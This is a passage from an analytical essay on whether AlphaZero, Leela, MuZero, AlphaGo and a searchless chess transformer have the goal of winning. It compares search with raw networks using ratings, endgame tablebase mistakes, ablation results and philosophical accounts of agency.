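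| Network | Raw network | Best-scoring legal move | 400 simulations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero (Ruoss and colleagues) | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela, older convolutional network (Ruoss and colleagues) | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| DeepMind transformer (Ruoss and colleagues) | – | 2299 | – |
| Leela, 240 million parameters (Monroe and Chalmers) | 2347 | 2385 | – |
| Leela, 191 million parameters (Monroe and colleagues) | 2374 | 2466 | – |

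Without search, AlphaZero lost 693 Elo in chess and the older Leela network lost 566. These losses are much smaller than in Go, partly because the chess search used only 400 simulations. In Go, five seconds per move would have allowed about 20,000 simulations at the speed of AlphaGo Zero's training games. AlphaZero weakened most at tactics. Its score on 10,000 puzzles that required the whole solution fell from 95.6% to 56.1%.

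Leela's newest network has made up most of this loss. As a raw network, it is about 100 Elo below AlphaZero with 400 simulations, and as a value player it is about level. (The 27-point lead over the 240-million-parameter network is within the margin of error.)

Monroe and colleagues also measured how much a better network helps when search is running. Their network was 278 Elo stronger than an older Leela network of similar size when both played without search, but only 105 to 112 Elo stronger when both guided the full engine. About half of the engine games were draws, which compresses rating differences. The gap probably also shrank because search corrects many of the weaker network's errors.

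A network without search can sometimes judge a position more accurately than a search can. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, in a lost position against Stockfish, built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break. In a single pass, their network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and put the chance of a draw at 76%. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated the position as an easy win for itself.

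The loss of strength is best understood as a loss of skill, since better training can replace much of what the search provided, as Jones also found in Hex. But the raw network's high ratings don't establish that it has the goal of winning, just as perfect play at tic-tac-toe doesn't establish that a lookup table has that goal.

### Mistakes in endgames with known results

Ratings only compare players with one another. But in endgames with few pieces, researchers can compare a player with perfect play, because computers have produced tables giving the result of every position with up to seven pieces. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used these tables to check two Leela networks, one from very early in training and one from much later. They tested about 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or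 loss, or a draw into a loss.

| Leela network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 2,062,448 | 171,949 |
| Late in training | 47,586 | 714 |

The late network chose a wrong move about once in 435 positions without search and once in 29,000 with it. Training mattered more than search in this comparison, since the late network without search made fewer than a third as many mistakes as the early network with search.

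Haque and colleagues also followed individual searches to see how they correct a mistake. In one position, the policy head gave a slightly higher probability to a queen move that only draws (10.7%) than to one that wins (9.7%). But the value head's estimate was 0.35 after the winning move and 0.01 after the drawing move, so the search switched to the winning move after a few simulations.

In another position, search made the choice worse. The policy head gave 35.6% to a winning pawn move and 34.8% to a king move that draws, so the system would have played the winning move without search. But the value head rated the pawn move lower than the king move, at 0.11 against 0.15, and the search still chose the king move after 1,600 simulations. It settled on the pawn move only after about 2,700, once the tree was deep enough to confirm the win.

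In queen-against-rook endings, which the team examined in more detail, search corrected every mistake when the relevant checkmate was close, but some mistakes remained when it was far away. This would be expected if the rules correct the network whenever the search reaches the end of the game, and the value head decides the move when it doesn't.

### MuZero with its search switched off

MuZero uses search in three ways. During training, search produces the targets for the policy output and chooses the moves in the games that the network learns from. During play, it chooses the moves. In 2020 Hamrick and colleagues switched these uses on and off separately in eight tasks, including two Atari games, simulated robot tasks, Sokoban and Go on a nine-by-nine board. They rescaled the scores so that an untrained network scored 0% and the full player 100%.

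| Where MuZero used full tree search | Median score |
| --- | --- |
| Nowhere (one-step look-ahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing moves in training only | 66.7% |
| Both uses in training | 90.3% |
| Both uses in training, and choosing moves in play | 100% |

A normally trained MuZero lost only about 10 percentage points in the median task when it played without search, while a MuZero that never had full search lost more than half of its score. Most of what search contributed was already in the weights before play began, which is the goal of amortized planning.

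The overall median of 90.3% is a poor guide to board games, because search during play was crucial in Go. It was also crucial in Acrobot, where the player has to swing up a double pendulum and balance it. In most of the other tasks, search during play gave only a small boost. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many popular test environments don't require much sophisticated reasoning, even some that look as if they should, such as Sokoban.

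More search could also lower scores. With 625 simulations, far more than the 10 to 50 used in training, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number. The test excluded Go, where Schrittwieser and colleagues had already found that more search helps. One likely reason for the drop is that small errors in the learned model build up over longer imagined sequences. Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator of the task raised the median by only about 2 points.

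### Adapting to something new

Search works out the consequences of each move afresh, so one would expect it to matter most in unfamiliar situations. Hamrick and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man, training MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then putting it in a maze of a different design.

With the learned model, search improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, and scores dropped sharply beyond that. Searching with a perfect simulator helped somewhat more, particularly when MuZero had trained on only a few mazes. But scores still levelled off well below those of a system trained directly on the new kind of maze, and they began to fall at 3,125 simulations. So in this test, removing search did little to reduce MuZero's ability to adapt.

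This seems to be because the search depends on network outputs that don't transfer well themselves. The team showed how strong this dependence is by replacing MuZero's search with a breadth-first search, which ignores the policy output, tries every action at one depth before going deeper, and picks the action with the highest value. Scores collapsed with any amount of this search, even when a perfect simulator supplied the positions.

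The clearest case is Sokoban, which has five possible actions. After five simulations, the breadth-first search has tried each action once and takes the one that leads to the highest value. It did much worse than the raw network's policy output. The value output learned mostly from states that MuZero reaches in its own play, so it is probably less accurate after actions that MuZero would rarely take. A player that always picks the action with the highest value will then often choose one because the network has overestimated it.

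The value players in chess follow nearly the same procedure as in Sokoban, yet AlphaZero played 215 Elo stronger with it than with its raw network alone. Nobody has compared the two cases directly. The difference may be because a bad chess move often loses a piece, which a value head can easily detect, while a single step in Sokoban usually changes the expected result so little that small errors in the estimates can change how the moves rank.

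Whether poor adaptation is evidence against a system having a goal depends on what has changed. In a new maze, the goal and the effects of actions stay the same, and MuZero's network receives the new walls as input. Low scores there are a failure of robustness, and mostly look like a lack of skill in an unfamiliar place.

In the example where checkmate loses, however, only the search can respond to the new rule, so removing the search removes some goal-directedness by the devaluation criterion. The causal criterion gives a similar result when moves have new effects that only the simulator contains. But the search doesn't always adapt reliably, as Tamassia and Böhmer found in their mazes.

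### Won games that the network does not finish

The DeepMind transformer sometimes reached an overwhelmingly winning position against a human or a bot and then failed to win. Ruoss and colleagues trace this to the way they prepared the training data. It happens as follows:

1. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score. The team converted all of these reports to a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three and a mate in ten got the same label.
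2. The network doesn't predict an exact percentage. It predicts which of 128 equal ranges the percentage falls into, and the top range covers everything above about 99.2%.
3. In a crushing position, many moves belong in the top range. Training gives the network almost no reason to prefer one of them, so tiny differences between its predictions decide the move.
4. The chosen move keeps the win but may bring it no closer. The network has no record of its earlier moves, so on the next turn it may start on a different way of winning.
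5. The game goes on, and each extra move is another chance to go wrong. If the risk of spoiling the win were 1% a move, 50 unnecessary moves would spoil it about 39% of the time.

In one game, a smaller version of the transformer had a knight check that forced mate in three, but it played a different knight check that forced mate in five. Nothing guaranteed that the network would continue with that line on later moves.

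The transformer's input makes this worse because it contains only the current position. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, and the transformer can't detect repetitions. The input to AlphaZero and Leela includes previous positions.

Ruoss and colleagues call these minor technical issues and added a workaround for each. If a move would complete a threefold repetition, their program sets that move's chance of winning to 50%. If the network scores its top five moves all above 99%, the program checks those scores with Stockfish. If Stockfish's scores confirm this, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish rates highest. The "searchless" player therefore uses Stockfish's search to finish games it is winning. The repetition rule works only one move ahead, so an opponent can still steer the game towards a forced repetition.

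The problem may have affected the transformer's ratings. On Lichess, it reached 2895 against humans but only 2299 when it played mostly bots. The team suggests that humans tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on. They also mention that ratings are poorly matched between the two groups of players, and that bots may punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

The mistake counts for Leela's endgames could not have revealed this kind of failure. Late in training, Leela's raw network made no mistakes with a king and queen against a lone king. But moving the queen back and forth forever would also have produced no mistakes, since each move preserves the win. Haque and colleagues leave open how often Leela would run into the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

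A program can also persist toward a win without search if it has a table listing the number of moves to mate for every position. It can finish any won game by always choosing a move that lowers that number, without remembering earlier moves. With a table that lists only wins, draws and losses, it can wander without getting closer to mate, as the transformer does. Leela's developers have added an output that predicts how many moves remain in the game, which could help to separate moves that all look winning.

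Leela's raw network can also follow a long plan when each step improves the position. In a game against Jan Timman, the grandmaster Nigel Short marched his king up a board full of pieces over four moves. Monroe and Chalmers report that their network chose the right move at each of the four turns. It probably hadn't memorized the game, since it trained on Leela's games against itself. It also stores no plan between moves, so each position must have been enough for it to find the next step.

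Search does not guarantee that a player will finish a won game. AlphaZero's training doesn't reward a quick win more than a slow one, and its search favors the quick win only slightly. Suppose one move gives checkmate, worth exactly 1, and another leads to positions that the value head scores at 0.99. With equal priors, an exploration constant of c = 1.5 and 800 simulations, the selection rule gives the mate about 438 visits and the other move 362. If the priors are 0.4 for the mate and 0.6 for the other move, the mate gets only about 357 visits, and the program plays the other move. But search applies the rules to future positions, so it can detect an approaching repetition and score it as a draw.

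The transformer's failure is harder to attribute to lack of skill than a lower rating or a missed tactic, because it played well enough to reach the winning position and estimated its chances correctly. Assuming that it is trying to win predicts its moves well until it is winning easily, but badly after that. Its moves in both phases fit the assumption that it seeks positions with a very high Stockfish score. This resembles Turner's suggestion that a trained system may pursue something that usually accompanies winning.

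By the interpretation criterion, the transformer does not qualify as having the goal of winning. This is due at least as much to the labels as to the absence of search, because a forced win had the same value in the labels as a finished one.

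## The argument that the agent is the combination, and the view that no single answer exists

The DeepMind transformer relies on Stockfish to finish some of the games it is winning, so any explanation of those wins has to include both programs. AlphaZero's search and network depend on each other much more closely, because nearly every simulation uses both. This suggests that the goal of winning belongs to the two together:

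1. If a player has a goal, the goal belongs to whatever controls the player's moves.
2. In normal play, neither the search nor the network controls AlphaZero's moves alone.
3. The search and the network together do control them.
4. So if AlphaZero has the goal of winning, it is the full player that has it.

The second premise is hard to dispute at ordinary search budgets. The search can select a different move from the one the policy head ranks highest, but it usually does so because of scores from the value head.

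The first premise is more doubtful. A car's engine and steering together control where the car goes, but the driver chooses the destination. Parts can share control of an action while the goal comes from somewhere else, so the argument needs a reason to think no single part of AlphaZero is like the driver.

If someone reverses the sign of every score that the search receives, including the results from the rules, the search still favours high averages, so it steers towards positions that the network rates as lost. Reversing the selection rule instead, so that it favours low averages, has the same effect. If someone makes both changes, they cancel out, and the program runs the same simulations and plays the same moves as before. So neither a score of +1 nor the preference for high scores represents winning by itself.

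The policy head's probabilities have no sign to reverse, so the case for including it has to rest on what it contributes to play.

### What each part added to AlphaGo

AlphaGo is convenient for studying this because its policy network, value network and rollouts were separate parts. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) reports a tournament between the full program and versions that lacked one or more of these parts. The full version scored each leaf with an equal mix of the value network's estimate and a rollout's result. It won at least 95% of its games against the other variants, equivalent to a lead of about 500 Elo. Without rollouts, AlphaGo was still stronger than every other Go program of the time.

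A stronger network did not always make AlphaGo a stronger player. One version of its policy network learned from human games, and a second was trained further through self-play. The second beat the first in more than 80% of games when neither used search, yet AlphaGo's search worked better with priors from the first. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because humans consider a variety of promising moves, while the self-play training concentrated on the single best one.

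They also tried networks of different sizes trained on human games. The table shows how often each one beat the standard network, first without search and then as part of AlphaGo.

| Policy network | Time for one evaluation | Wins without search | Wins inside AlphaGo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 2.8 ms | 36% | 53% |
| Standard | 4.8 ms | 50% | 50% |
| Large | 7.1 ms | 67% | 55% |
| Large, averaged over eight rotations and reflections of the board | 55.3 ms | 69% | 5% |

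The network that played best without search was by far the weakest when combined with search, presumably because each evaluation took more than eleven times as long as the standard network's and left time for far fewer simulations.

These results support the second premise, since AlphaGo's moves clearly depended on all of its parts. They are weaker evidence that every part shares in the goal, because faster processors would also have made AlphaGo stronger.

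### Why a policy network helps

In the LessWrong post *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer?*, faul sname (2023) asked why the policy network helps at all. The value network and the rollouts estimate what each move leads to and how good that is. A player that used only these would be consequentialist, meaning that it chose moves purely by their predicted results. In faul sname's description, the policy network is an "adaptation executor" that matches patterns and doesn't weigh outcomes, so it seemed odd that adding it should strengthen a consequentialist player.

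The simplest explanation for using a policy network is that it saves time. An empty Go board has 361 legal moves, and scoring them all with the value network would take 361 evaluations, while the policy network rates them all in one. In one position from the AlphaGo paper, the policy network gave about 35% to the move that AlphaGo eventually played, roughly 126 times what the move would get if all 361 had equal priors. That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because AlphaGo without its policy network still took priors from a simple pattern-matching program.

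The explanation faul sname favoured was errors in the value network. If a position is lost but the value network doesn't rate it as a certain loss, the network will overrate moves that keep the loss hidden. A separately trained policy network might not favour the same moves, so it could partly correct the error.

Another reply is that the best move to examine is not always the move that looks best. Some kinds of move usually fail but occasionally win outright. If a network can recognise these moves but can't tell which ones will work, they are worth searching despite their low average value. AlphaZero's policy head learns from the visit shares roughly which moves are worth searching. AlphaGo's policy network learned only to predict expert moves, although the suggestion about the variety of human moves is similar to this reply.

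Participants disagreed about whether AlphaGo could do without the policy network if it had about 40 times as much computation for search, and nobody reported testing this. If it could, that would support Gwern's view that the network only saves time. But AlphaGo had five seconds a move in the tournament, and under a fixed limit, saving time changes which move the program plays.

### Planning a few steps and then relying on cached values

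Psychologists have found a similar combination in people. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, proposed that people often simulate the first k steps of a plan and then use stored values for the rest. They call this "plan-until-habit". The value of an action is

Q = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ · Q_habit

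The r terms are the rewards in the simulated steps, γ is a discount on the future, and Q_habit is the stored value of what comes after. With k = 0 the choice is purely habitual, and with a very large k it is purely planned. In AlphaZero, a simulation's whole score comes from the last term unless the simulation reaches the end of the game.

To test the idea, they had 30 students make two choices in a row, which led to one of four final states. Only one of these held a reward, and it stayed in place for about five rounds before moving. Each choice led to its usual next state 70% of the time and to a different one 30% of the time. After a rewarded round, the three strategies recommend different first choices:

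| First and second transitions in the rewarded round | Full planning | One step of planning, then cached values | Pure habit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual, usual | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual, unusual | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Unusual, usual | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Unusual, unusual | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

Half of the students had 2 seconds for each response and half had 0.7 seconds. In both groups, a mixture of full planning and plan-until-habit explained the first choices best, and pure habit added nothing. The students under time pressure relied more on cached values. The groups were small, and one comparison between them, after unrewarded rounds, showed no significant difference.

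In this task, a student who planned one step and had no cached values would score both first choices at zero and have no reason to prefer either. Without the value head, AlphaZero's search would have much the same problem in a quiet chess position.

Habits can also guide where a planner searches, much as AlphaZero's priors do. In *Habits of Mind*, Éltető and Dayan (2023) consider how familiar action sequences could focus a search on frequently used paths and let it jump several steps at a time.

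In most earlier accounts, planning and habit compete for control of an action. In plan-until-habit, the planner's calculation includes the cached value, so it makes little sense to ask which one chose the action. This favours the combination argument, but it also makes goal-directedness a matter of degree. If an outcome loses its value, the choice changes immediately when the outcome lies within the simulated steps, and otherwise only after the cached values change. AlphaZero would behave this way in the game where checkmate loses.

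### Policies and agents

Turner recommended calling trained systems "policies" instead of "agents", and a commenter asked what this would mean for AlphaZero. The program takes in a position and returns a move, so the policy would be the whole input-output function. The commenter thought people would find this confusing, because one part of the program is already called the policy network and is connected only very indirectly to the final move.

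Someone defended the proposal in a reply, arguing that a policy is just a way of acting that depends on the situation, whether it involves foresight or is purely reflexive. On this definition, the full player and the raw network are two different policies. Sutton and Barto's textbook definition also allows a policy to involve extensive computation, such as a search. The person replying admitted that they had not found "policy" used in this sense in a quick look through the AlphaZero paper.

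Another commenter argued that a network is not the right type of thing to be an agent, because it only outputs probabilities. Something else has to pick a move from them and play it, so only the complete system acts.

Both suggestions make the full player the natural unit for describing behaviour. But neither can determine where the goal is, because the minimax player and the lookup table in tic-tac-toe produce the same move in every position.

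In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained to reproduce given answers by supervised learning are not. Both kinds learn to respond selectively to their inputs, but he argues that only reinforcement learning is sensitive to how useful an output is for bringing about something else.

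This gives an odd result for AlphaGo. The policy network that guided its search would not be an agent, because it learned from human moves by supervised learning. The version trained further by reinforcement learning would qualify, but AlphaGo played better when the supervised version guided the search. AlphaZero's policy head is harder to classify. It learns to match the share of visits the search gave each move, as in supervised learning, but the search looks for winning moves and is part of a larger process of reinforcement learning.

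In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) distinguished several forms of agency. He argued that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form, and that those that search forward with a model can do something that may reasonably count as acting for reasons. By this standard, AlphaZero without its search might keep the minimal form but would lose the second, unless its network does enough searching of its own.

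### When the parts disagree

In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) found that AlphaZero's parts often disagree about how to reach its goal, though one might expect them to agree if the full player has a single goal. They trained AlphaZero on three games in which the correct result of a position can be computed: tic-tac-toe, a four-by-four version of it, and Connect Four. In ordinary tic-tac-toe it soon played perfectly, yet in some positions the policy head picked a winning move while the value head predicted a loss.

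To measure the disagreement, they turned the value head's estimates into move probabilities:

π_v(a) = exp(v(a)) / Σ exp(v(b))

Here v(a) is the estimate after move a, and the sum covers all legal moves. Misalignment is the KL divergence between AlphaZero's usual move probabilities, which come from visit counts, and π_v.

Suppose one move wins, the only other move loses, and AlphaZero is certain to play the winning one. If the value head scores them correctly at +1 and −1, π_v gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and the misalignment is 0.13. If the value head swaps the scores, the misalignment is 2.13. The measure is flawed, though, because π_v can never put nearly all its probability on one move. With seven losing moves instead of one, a correct value head would still produce a misalignment of 0.67.

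Grupen and colleagues trace the problem to AlphaZero's training, which penalises errors in each of the two heads but not contradictions between them. The value head was least accurate in positions that training had rarely or never reached. A version trained from random starting positions had accurate values but still showed high misalignment between the heads.

Their remedy changes training in two ways. The program sometimes chooses moves by π_v instead of by search, which pushes the two heads towards agreement. It also makes rotated, reflected and colour-swapped copies of each position, and adds to the training data the copy whose value differs most from the original's. Together, these changes halved the misalignment in ordinary tic-tac-toe.

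For the two larger games, they had AlphaZero play against itself while always choosing its least likely move. From 100,000 such matches of each game, they collected endgame positions that the value head had badly misjudged. The value errors below appear to be squared, so the largest possible error is 4.

| Game | Positions found | Misalignment, before and after | Average value error, before and after |
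| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-by-four tic-tac-toe | 10,241 | 1.41 → 0.327 | 2.63 → 1.20 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 | 0.975 → 0.425 | 2.36 → 1.29 |

The "before" figures are far worse than they would be in normal play, because the team was looking for mistakes. A longer work, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), adds that the remedy produced a policy network that played much better without search, though still not optimally.

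This disagreement doesn't seriously weaken the combination argument. The two heads' outputs differ on who is winning or which move wins, not on which result to aim for. A person can also find the best move in a position they wrongly believe is lost. In the forgotten puzzles, too, the outputs differ on the move and not the result to aim for, as the value head usually rates the winning move higher than the one the network plays. If anything, disagreement is a reason to attribute the goal to the full player, because someone who looked only at the value head would often mispredict the move.

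However, Grupen and colleagues describe the search as masking the network's faults, which is equally consistent with the view that the search is the agent. Their games are also short enough that even a small search often reaches the end, so it has more correct results to settle a disagreement with than a search in a chess middlegame would.

### What counts as part of the player

The computer's clock also helps determine AlphaZero's moves. If it ran fast, a search with a time limit would stop early and might choose a different move. Time limits affected the students' choices in the same way, but nobody would call the stopwatch part of a student's mind. So something can help cause a move without being part of the agent.

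*Agency from a causal perspective* offers one possible principle, which is that goal-directed agents do things for reasons. A clock fails this test because it would tick the same way whatever the moves led to. But the test may be too strict for the combination argument. When someone changes the payoff during play, the network's outputs don't change either, so the test would exclude the network as well as the clock.

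A looser principle would include anything that supplies information about which moves lead to a win. The network, the simulator and the code that scores finished games would qualify, but the clock and the power supply would not. In won positions, the principle would also make Stockfish part of the player built on DeepMind's transformer, which seems right. But an opponent's moves can supply such information too. Block's Jones gets all of his good moves from his two opponents, who are not parts of him. The principle therefore works only if we have already decided where the player ends and its surroundings begin.

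### The view that no single answer exists

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that there is no single correct place to draw the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on what the person is doing. For a learning program with a neural network, the boundary could enclose the random-number generator and the whole network, or only the last few layers.

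They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and argue that whether a system has it depends on four choices, which together make up a "reference frame". AlphaZero offers at least two options for each:

| Choice | One option | Another option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The boundary of the system | The search, with the network outside | The search and the network together |
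| The variables used to decide what causes the move | The position and the move | The position, the priors, the leaf values and the move |
| What makes a goal meaningful | Any goal that fits the moves | Only a goal that helps to predict them |
| What counts as adapting | Playing different moves in different positions | Playing a different move when the payoff changes |

The last row explains much of the disagreement about the raw network. The network adapts under the first option, because it responds to every new position, but not under the second, because it always gives the same answer to the same input.

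Abel and colleagues call such choices arbitrary. They present their case as a philosophical argument and leave a proof and a formal definition of a frame to future work.

Shah reaches a milder version of the same conclusion in the discussion of *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*. Shah thinks habitual and goal-directed thinking lie on a smooth spectrum with no clear dividing line. Another commenter there took roughly Dennett's view of what makes something an agent.

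Others still hope for one definition. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes that agency has a single essential property, the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently. AlphaZero's search clearly meets this condition with the help of its simulator, and the raw network might meet it through internal look-ahead. But a system could model the outcomes of its actions without using them to choose what to do, so this definition would not locate the goal. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose three criteria instead: action based on beliefs and desires, coherent action that follows from a model of the world, and action with traceable causes. New definitions are still appearing, so people who disagree about AlphaZero may well be using the word "agency" differently.

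### The objection from altered systems

One objection to the view that no single answer exists is that it gives up on a real question, which is how the system would behave if someone altered it. The answer to that question doesn't depend on how "agent" is defined. If the rules were changed so that checkmate loses, the search and the raw network would make different choices about an immediate mate. Similarly, a car's speed depends on the frame of reference, but all observers agree on whether it hit another car.

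This also gives a reason to prefer some frames to others. A frame that counts any change of move as adapting does not distinguish the search from the raw network, so it cannot be used to predict that they will behave differently when the payoff changes. Abel and colleagues mention predictive and explanatory power as a possible basis for choosing a frame. The choice is therefore not arbitrary for someone who wants to know what a system will do under new conditions.

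A defender of frame-dependence can reply that "altered" is also incomplete until someone specifies what stays the same. The raw network should keep giving checkmate if its weights stay fixed, but not if training continues under the new payoff. Anyone running such a system will know whether its weights will change, so they can usually tell which case they are asking about.
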